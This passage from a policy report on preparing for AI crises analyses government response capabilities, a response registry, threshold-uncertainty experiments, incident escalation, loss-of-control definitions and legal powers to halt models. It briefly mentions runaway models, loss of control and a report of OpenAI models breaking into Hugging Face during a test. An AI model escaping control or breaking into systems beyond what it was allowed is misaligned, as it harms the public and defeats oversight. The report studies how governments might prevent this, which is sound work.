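Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding class. Some needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had an independent 90 percent chance of working, all of them would work only 28 percent of the time. Even at 99 percent each, the response would fail about one time in nine. The biological scenarios had few indispensable capabilities.

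The raters thought governments could improvise less against loss of control and concentration of power than against biological and cyber threats, where existing institutions can handle part of the response. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could produce without preparation was 62 percent for loss of control, 57 percent for concentration of power, 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyber threats. Preparing for the very worst cases might require few additional capabilities, since containment (of computing power, models, deployments and infrastructure) was the only one that came up in existential scenarios but not in lesser global catastrophes.

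These ratings are informed guesses, since no state has faced most of the scenarios. They assume a generally competent government, so they describe what a crisis would require, not what any particular country has. Every scenario counts equally, so the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the results.

For a planner using DAPP, the matrix's biggest omission is that it identifies capabilities a government should have but sets no triggers for starting to build them. For each capability that officials cannot improvise, someone still has to estimate the lead time and set a trigger that far ahead of the need. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two first steps that take few resources and need no trigger: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking which contacts already exist with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators.

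### Filing responses in advance

Even well-prepared organizations can interfere with each other if they don't know one another's plans. Mengesha's proposed registry is meant to solve this problem. A public authority would maintain a set of crisis scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would cause them to act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts. It might find that an AI company was counting on a cloud provider to cut off a runaway model within an hour, while the provider planned to wait for a court order.

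The scenarios could be public and the responses confidential. Organizations with good plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or an advantage in bidding for government contracts. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios.

Mengesha concedes several objections:

- Rival countries and companies will not want to reveal their weaknesses, so a worldwide registry is unrealistic for now.
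- Organizations may file impressive plans that they cannot or will not carry out.
- Officials may mistake a complete set of filings for real preparation.
- Companies could push for a narrow set of scenarios, and agencies for one that expands their own powers.
- Without enforcement, nobody can guarantee that the filers will comply.

Mengesha argues that an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later, especially if institutions have to learn by practice. A single country or a group of companies could begin with some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. That would be enough to reveal honest misunderstandings, such as two agencies each expecting the other to lead, but it would do less about broken promises. Making companies post a bond helps only if someone can show that the trigger was reached, and Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests suggest how hard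 that could be.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Experiments on climate cooperation give another reason to doubt voluntary promises. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges. In some versions, they did not know the size of the loss, the number of chips needed, or both.

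| What was uncertain | Average chips bought | Groups sure to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Chips needed (100 to 200) | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

In the last two versions, 16 of the 20 groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80 percent chance of it. Cooperation collapsed only when the threshold was uncertain. The second row contradicts Mengesha's claim that it also collapses when the consequences are uncertain.

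The incentives explain why. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine students buy 15 chips each, the tenth can avoid a €15 loss by spending €6. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of a loss by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5-cent payment, but an expensive chip costs €1. The ten members together gain €2 from it, so the group would do best to buy 200 chips, although no individual has a selfish reason to pay for the expensive ones. Buying an expensive chip is in a student's own interest only if

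15 ÷ (width of the uncertain range) + 0.05 ≥ 1

This holds when the range is no wider than about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested the prediction with 500 students and five ranges.

| Chips needed | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
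| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between the second and third rows, as the formula predicts. The last column shows that the students' pledges became less reliable as the threshold became less certain, which weakens the case for a registry of nonbinding plans.

Better information may arrive partway through a crisis. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether it helps people act together. They had 240 people, in groups of six, contribute money over ten rounds. When groups knew they needed $120, nine of ten raised it. When they knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, three of ten raised $120. Four of ten did so when a warning in round six narrowed the range to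 $84–$156, and seven of ten when it narrowed the range to $108–$132. With so few groups, even the difference between three and seven could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups given the most precise warning raised the $132 needed to be sure of reaching the threshold.

AI planners are far from that precision. Even METR's time horizons, which measure danger only indirectly, can be very uncertain for a single model. Planners often can't agree on probabilities either. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, a study with a similar design, found that cooperation suffered most when players did not know how likely each threshold was. Early signals that players were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly helped them cooperate.

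Some differences between the experiments and AI development suggest that coordination would be easier for AI companies, and others suggest it would be harder. The students were equals playing for small sums and couldn't punish one another, whereas a handful of AI companies deal with each other for years and governments can penalize them. But generous students could make up for selfish ones because all the chips went into one total. If one careless developer can cause a disaster alone, extra caution by the others may not prevent it. And if danger rises gradually with capability, there may be no single threshold to coordinate around.

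Governments could reduce the uncertainty by paying for tests and sharing the results. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) modeled people who can pay to learn the threshold. Buying the information was worthwhile for an individual only if it cost much less than contributing to the common effort. When buyers shared what they learned with their group, cooperation began at lower levels of risk, but false information reduced cooperation. The people in the model follow a few fixed strategies, so the results only modestly support creating a public testing body.

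Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out of it. A government could similarly attach a known penalty to a known test result, even if nobody knew exactly where the danger began. If a company would lose access to a large market at a stated score, it would face a threshold as definite as the 150 chips.

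### Which incidents need a response?

Governments must also be able to decide which AI incidents call for international coordination. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for this decision. Assessors first ask whether AI helped cause the incident. They then escalate three kinds of incident immediately, even if nobody has been hurt: AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. The World Health Organization has a similar rule for smallpox, requiring countries to report the first case.

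For other incidents, the assessors consider how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it is reversible. They can group incidents with a shared cause and judge them together. A near miss may lead to an alert, a lower level of response.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. Five led to escalation and two to an alert, and they discarded three. One discarded case was an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Discarding it may have been correct, but a test of causation could screen out a serious threat in this way while investigators are still gathering evidence. The same team designed and applied the criteria, and had no independent set of correct answers to check the results against.

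Their criticism of existing law is more persuasive. Under California's SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer would not see how the thieves used the weights, so confirmation might come only after an attack. Developers usually see the first signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them, which is a strong argument for requiring them to report before anyone is harmed.

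Rules about single incidents also miss harm that accumulates. At the peak, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images an hour, none of which would look like a catastrophe alone. For such continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend monitoring the rate and escalating when it exceeds an agreed tolerance, as banks do with fraud. Companies would first have to define and count the harms in the same way, which they do not yet do.

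### Planning for a loss of control

Loss of control, the demanding class in the government matrix, also has the least settled definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare the definitions in use in a playbook on the subject. The *International AI Safety Report* applies the term to cases with no clear path to regaining control, while the EU's code of practice uses it without necessarily implying that control is gone for good. The difference matters for a trigger because a government that waited until there was no clear path to regaining control would find most of its response plan useless.

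Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps requiring a lot of resources. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Emergency planning can do the most good in bounded cases and in stopping deviations from growing into them.

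Some of the work can begin before anyone knows which capabilities are dangerous. Stix and colleagues advise organizations to limit where they deploy an AI system, what it can access, and what it is allowed to do. An AI system that schedules repairs on a power grid, for instance, does not need the ability to switch off the power. They also advise preparing emergency plans that cover a wide range of situations and are easy to activate. They argue that these precautions would remain necessary even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right goals, because such systems could still malfunction.

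### Powers to test, restrict and halt a model

In December 2026, the European Union has clearer powers over AI models than the United States or Britain.

| | Main powers in force | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies | May not cover research on unreleased models |
| United Kingdom | Test models by agreement, and make general emergency regulations | Apparently no specific power to halt a model |
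| United States | License chip exports, and apply an unpublished federal framework to models | No federal statute written to let officials block a dangerous model |

The EU's powers under its AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. The Next Web reported that month that fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's powers over unreleased models are less clear. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such testing.

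Britain appears to have no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute has tested many of the strongest models, but with the developers' cooperation. In an emergency, ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations when existing law is not enough. The government did not use those powers even for COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues add that Britain assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, but its risk register treats AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible sudden crisis. They found no named body responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require across departments.

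The US government's powers are harder to describe because it has not published some of the rules. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's framework a de facto licensing system for AI models. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. That month, President Donald Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, but *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) reports that the announcement did not specify its powers.

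The government can still be powerful without published rules. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argues that its power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression. Officials with such discretion might act quickly, but companies cannot prepare for a trigger that has not been published. Officials may have less discretion over open-weight models. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

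Several proposals in Congress would create explicit powers to block or shut down AI systems. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a draft that would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill, prompted by the Hugging Face attack, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm". A response plan has to settle in advance who would use such a switch, what it would turn off, and when its use would be justified. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have not made these points clear.

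In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* counted three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which had become law. Most of the measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's time horizon keeps growing at its latest rate, it will become 32 times as long in that period. If Congress waited for a dangerous capability before passing the bill, the regulator would get powers designed for much weaker models.

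## When is it better to act at once or on a forecast?

Planners who cannot predict when a dangerous capability will arrive have two main alternatives to waiting for a signpost. They can assign rough probabilities to the possible dates and choose the plan with the best expected result, or they can act immediately because they expect the harm to be permanent and the warning too short to use. The choice depends mostly on how bad it would be to act too early or too late, and on how long the response takes.

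### What rough odds are worth

In the earlier cost table, Plan A was to run a safeguard from the start, Plan B to rely on a forecast of arrival in year 3, and Plan C to monitor and respond. No plan was cheapest for every arrival date, but a planner who assigns probabilities to the dates can rank the plans by expected cost.

| Chance of arrival in years 1, 3 and 6 | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
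| 10%, 80% and 10% | 80 | 58 | 72 |
| One third each | 80 | 77 | 70 |
| 80%, 10% and 10% | 80 | 114 | 86 |

The planner doesn't need precise odds. If the planner divides the remaining probability evenly between years 1 and 6, Plan B is cheaper than Plan C whenever the chance of arrival in year 3 is above 49 percent. A planner who has good reason to believe the first row but chooses Plan C pays 14 more than necessary on average. Choosing Plan B when the three dates are equally likely costs only 7 more than necessary. Trusting the forecast and choosing Plan B costs 34 more than Plan A if year 1 was the likely date all along.

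The philosopher John Broome defends this approach for climate policy. According to Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022), he accepts that the evidence does not settle the probabilities but advises policymakers to use their best guesses: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded."

Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of nonexperts or from earlier forecasts that had failed. Short-range forecasts have a more useful record. From 2021 to 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores. The Metaculus community and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, while a group of superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin and did so again the next year. Planners can use such results to decide whose forecasts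 to trust for the next year or two. Nobody has a comparable record for dates decades away, so the case for using expected value is much stronger over short periods.

### Is "good enough in most futures" a sound rule?

RDM analysts often recommend robust satisficing instead, a rule that favors the plan that is good enough across the widest range of possibilities. Mogensen and Thorstad, philosophers at Oxford, examined this rule. The main argument for it is that a plan such as Plan B can be the best one on somebody's best guess of the odds and disastrous on other odds that the evidence does not exclude.

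Supporters cannot yet show that the rule works in practice for long-term policy, because the results are still decades away. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore think the rule's appeal has to rest on intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable.

They picture a committee in which each member holds one set of odds that fits the evidence. If the planner may choose any plan that some member thinks best, one eccentric member can overrule all the others. If the planner looks only at each plan's worst expected result, the most pessimistic member decides. Robust satisficing seems fairer because it counts how many members find each plan acceptable.

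To say that "most" of the committee approves, the planner has to weight its members, and those weights look like probabilities. Suppose the committee has two members, who hold the odds in the first two rows of the table, and the planner thinks each is equally likely to be right. Averaging their odds gives a 57 percent chance of arrival in year 3, and Plan B has the lowest expected cost, at 67. The planner is now using a single set of odds, which contradicts the starting assumption that none was available. Leonard Savage, who proposed the minimax regret rule, made this objection to probabilities of probabilities.

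One reply is that no member of the committee has to be right. If the evidence is vague, the reasonable response may be an equally vague state of mind, which only the whole committee represents. Weighting the members would then not be a guess about which one is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. They point out that RDM's developers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists.

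The reply is even weaker when analysts count futures rather than sets of odds, as the Inland Empire team did, because exactly one future will happen. Choosing the plan that succeeds in the most futures gives the same answer as assuming that all futures are equally likely and choosing the plan with the best chance of success. Operations researchers pointed out this equivalence for a similar rule in 1972.

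A planner could also count how often each plan is the best, rather than how often it is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad compare these two rules to voting systems. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. If someone adds a second, slightly different combination, the majority may split 30–30, and the tax alone would then win. Letting voters approve of as many options as they like avoids this problem. The problem matters for planners because they can divide almost any plan into several similar versions.

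This defense works only if "good enough" is a fixed standard, but regret depends on which other plans are on the list. In the three-plan example, when Plan C's safeguard started a year and a half after the capability arrived, adding a comparison with perfect foresight reversed the ranking of Plans A and C. Regret is also an odd way to measure catastrophe. If the climate ran out of control and nothing could have prevented it, regret would be zero, but it would still be a catastrophe. Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm verdict on the rule, and say that other voting systems might do better than the one they use to defend it.

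Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared maximizing expected value, the precautionary principle and three versions of robust planning. They used a simulated lake that pollution could damage permanently above an unknown threshold. The three robust versions led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and planners have enough options to choose from. Robust planning helps less when planners have fairly reliable probability estimates or only two crude options.

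### Choosing futures is a way of weighting them

The choice of which futures to test can affect which plan looks better, even if nobody mentions probability. If an analyst tests arrival in each year from 1 to 6, Plan C costs 68 on average and Plan B costs 70. Leaving out year 1 as far-fetched amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and the averages become 63 for Plan C and 58 for Plan B, making Plan B cheaper.

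Even when everyone agrees on the range of a capability's possible doubling times, choosing between two seemingly neutral ways of spacing the test cases can double the share of fast futures. Suppose the agreed range is two to eight months. If the analyst spaces the cases evenly by doubling time, a third of them have a doubling time of four months or less. If the analyst spaces them evenly by doublings per year, from 1.5 to 6, two-thirds do.

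Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, use the term "scenario neutrality" for the assumption that such choices don't matter. Several studies of water planning contradict it. According to *The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty*, which concerns the Colorado River Basin, treating uncertain factors as uniform and independent can bias which policies look robust. Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, point out that analysts must choose ranges and distributions even when using methods meant to avoid probabilities. In a study of a fictional lake, however, different ways of generating futures changed the robustness scores but not the ranking of the options.

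Ciullo and colleagues found that the ranking could change on the lower Po River in Italy, where levees protect 17 separate areas. They treated the water level at which each levee would fail as deeply uncertain. In 2014 a levee on the Secchia, a tributary of the Po, failed in a minor flood because animals had burrowed into it. Engineers' models of levee failure do not usually include animal burrows.

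Their remedy is to run the simulations first and bring in people's beliefs afterward. Each simulated future gets a weight:

weight = probability density under someone's beliefs ÷ probability density used to generate the futures

The analyst can then recalculate every plan's performance for any set of beliefs without rerunning the model, and can see which beliefs would change the plans' ranking.

The same step works for the earlier test of a safety framework in 48 futures. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both accept the four doubling times in the test. The pessimist splits 80 percent of the probability equally between the two fastest, and the optimist puts 80 percent on the two slowest.

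| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the framework fails | 71% | 33% |
| Chance with a third doubling of buffer | 47% | 12% |
| Reduction, in percentage points | 24 | 22 |

They disagree widely about how likely the framework is to fail, but almost agree about how much the larger buffer would help. A planner deciding whether to pay for the buffer may therefore not need to settle how likely failure is. This answers the hidden-weighting objection better than claiming that the original list was neutral.

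### When a warning would come too late

A signpost is useful only if it gives enough warning to complete the response. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides a response into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and intervening. All four steps have to fit into the warning period, although an automatic shutdown can skip some of them. If they do not fit and the harm is permanent, waiting for the signpost means accepting the harm.

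Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest version of this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think superintelligence could kill everyone if developers build it soon, and they propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a limit several existing models had already exceeded, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also restrict some AI research and ban clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities.

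Their case for stopping now does not depend on predicting when a dangerous ability will appear. Nobody can do that reliably, and some advances come with little warning. Waiting also makes a halt harder. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. By then, more chips will be in more places, and some countries may have built secret data centers.

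Better algorithms make the problem worse by reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring a training run of that size. This is why they want to restrict research too.

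Someone who accepts expected value can reach a similar conclusion without their certainty about the danger. In the three-plan example, a year of the safeguard costs 10 whether or not the capability exists, and prevents harm of 40 if it does. A planner who is not monitoring should turn the safeguard on when

chance that the capability has arrived ≥ yearly cost of the safeguard ÷ yearly harm it prevents

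Here that chance is 25 percent. If the capability came with AGI, a planner who trusted the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel would wait until about the early 2040s, while one who trusted Lifland and colleagues would start by the end of 2027. But if the harm were 4,000 a year, the required chance would fall to 0.25 percent, and a planner would have to be more than 99.75 percent sure that the capability had not arrived to leave the safeguard off. The forecast date matters less as the harm grows relative to the cost of preventing it.

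Sarma and colleagues point out that this reasoning can justify almost any spending on safety if the imagined harm is large enough. The drawbacks of acting early are also easy to overlook because they are spread out and hard to count. Rules may favor large companies that can afford to comply, limit defensive uses of AI, or discourage research, so that nobody ever sees the benefits it would have brought. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the opposite warning, that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

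Political support is another obstacle. Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not ready to sign their agreement, and that signing it would mean giving up benefits from AI and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. A halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months. They suggest that countries could begin with transparency measures and add restrictions as support grows, and argue that a draft agreement would be valuable in a crisis. These are good reasons to prepare for a halt, but they do not show that governments can achieve one before the danger arrives.

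### What the extra time would buy

A halt reduces the danger only if people use the time to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than 12 months. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research.

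In the main scenario, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. That takes about 17 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to it. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the regulator has 30 months at most. If safety research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, the work takes 34 months, so no policy can fulfil both promises.

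The company can do safety research first and catch up on capabilities later if it is productive enough. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a year's delay it can do the capability research it had planned with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. At the lowest productivity for which one such plan works, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

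These figures are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The result about timing is more likely to hold up. Safety research may become more productive as AI improves, which is a reason to delay some of it. But a later pause cannot undo the risks the company has already taken, so the case for waiting weakens as the early risks grow.

People can learn about a technology by scaling it up as well as by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people can study in both ways but cannot scale back down. A complete halt gives up whatever people could learn only by building. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator who does not know what a company knows, or how much it cares about harm to others, gets the best worst-case result from a speed limit that changes as evidence arrives.

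This looks like a compromise between a halt and a signpost, because the company can continue while the regulator learns. But the regulator in the model calculates the limit from an initial probability that the technology is beneficial, and must be able to measure how far the company has scaled it. AI regulators have no agreed estimate of that probability or measure of scale.

### Sorting decisions by their timing

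Governments and companies can use different approaches for different policies. Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. Planners can sort policies in practice by also considering how long each step takes.

| Kind of step | Examples | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Useful whenever AI advances | Expertise in testing models, incident reporting, backup systems | Now |
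| Slow to prepare | Legal powers, secure data centers, capacity to retrain workers | Now, or at a very early trigger |
| Quick to start but costly to maintain | Withholding a model, paying extra unemployment benefits | When a signpost reaches its trigger |

Resilience belongs mostly in the first row. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that harmful AI accidents may become common, so a country's long-run gains depend on both how quickly it adopts AI and how well it limits the damage. A country that came second in building advanced AI could still end up better off if it handled accidents better. Jackson cites a survey of companies already using AI in which only one in five had a mature system for governing AI agents. Spending on resilience is a sound hedge, but it uses money that could be spent on other things.

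Many policies belong in more than one row. A government can wait for job losses before paying extra unemployment benefits, but Sarma and colleagues note that the budget and administrative systems behind them take years of work, so the government should build those early. Similarly, a minister can sign an order using emergency powers over AI in a day, but only if the government has already settled who has the authority, as Mengesha and colleagues urge.

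Security against dangerous capabilities is the hardest case, because it is slow to build and expensive to maintain. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, since being unprepared would do much more harm than building testing capacity too early. That argument is strong for testing and preparation but weaker for a broad ban on research, which would do far more harm if the danger turned out to be distant.

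Planners should also ask whether they can undo a step. A company that releases a model's weights today cannot take them back, but if it waits, it can still release them next month. Waiting keeps both options open, so the company needs less evidence to justify waiting than to justify a permanent ban.

### Forecasts inside the triggers

A planner who relies on signposts still has to forecast how fast they will change, and rough probabilities for the possible rates can help when the rate is uncertain. In the earlier example of a safeguard that takes ten months to replace, the right trigger was a time horizon of 2.8 hours if the horizon doubled every four months and 5.9 hours if it doubled every seven months.

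Suppose being a year early costs 10 and being a year late costs 30, as in the three-plan example. The 2.8-hour trigger costs about 6 more than necessary if growth is slow, because the replacement is ready more than seven months early. The 5.9-hour trigger costs about 11 more than necessary if growth is fast, because the replacement is four months late. The 2.8-hour trigger therefore has the lower expected cost if the chance of fast growth is above roughly 37 percent.

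The planner still has to estimate a probability, but this one is easier to estimate than the chance of AGI by 2050, because it covers the next ten months and the planner can soon check whether it was reasonable against new readings. If growth is faster than expected, the planner can lower the trigger for the next safeguard and may still have time to speed up work on the current one.
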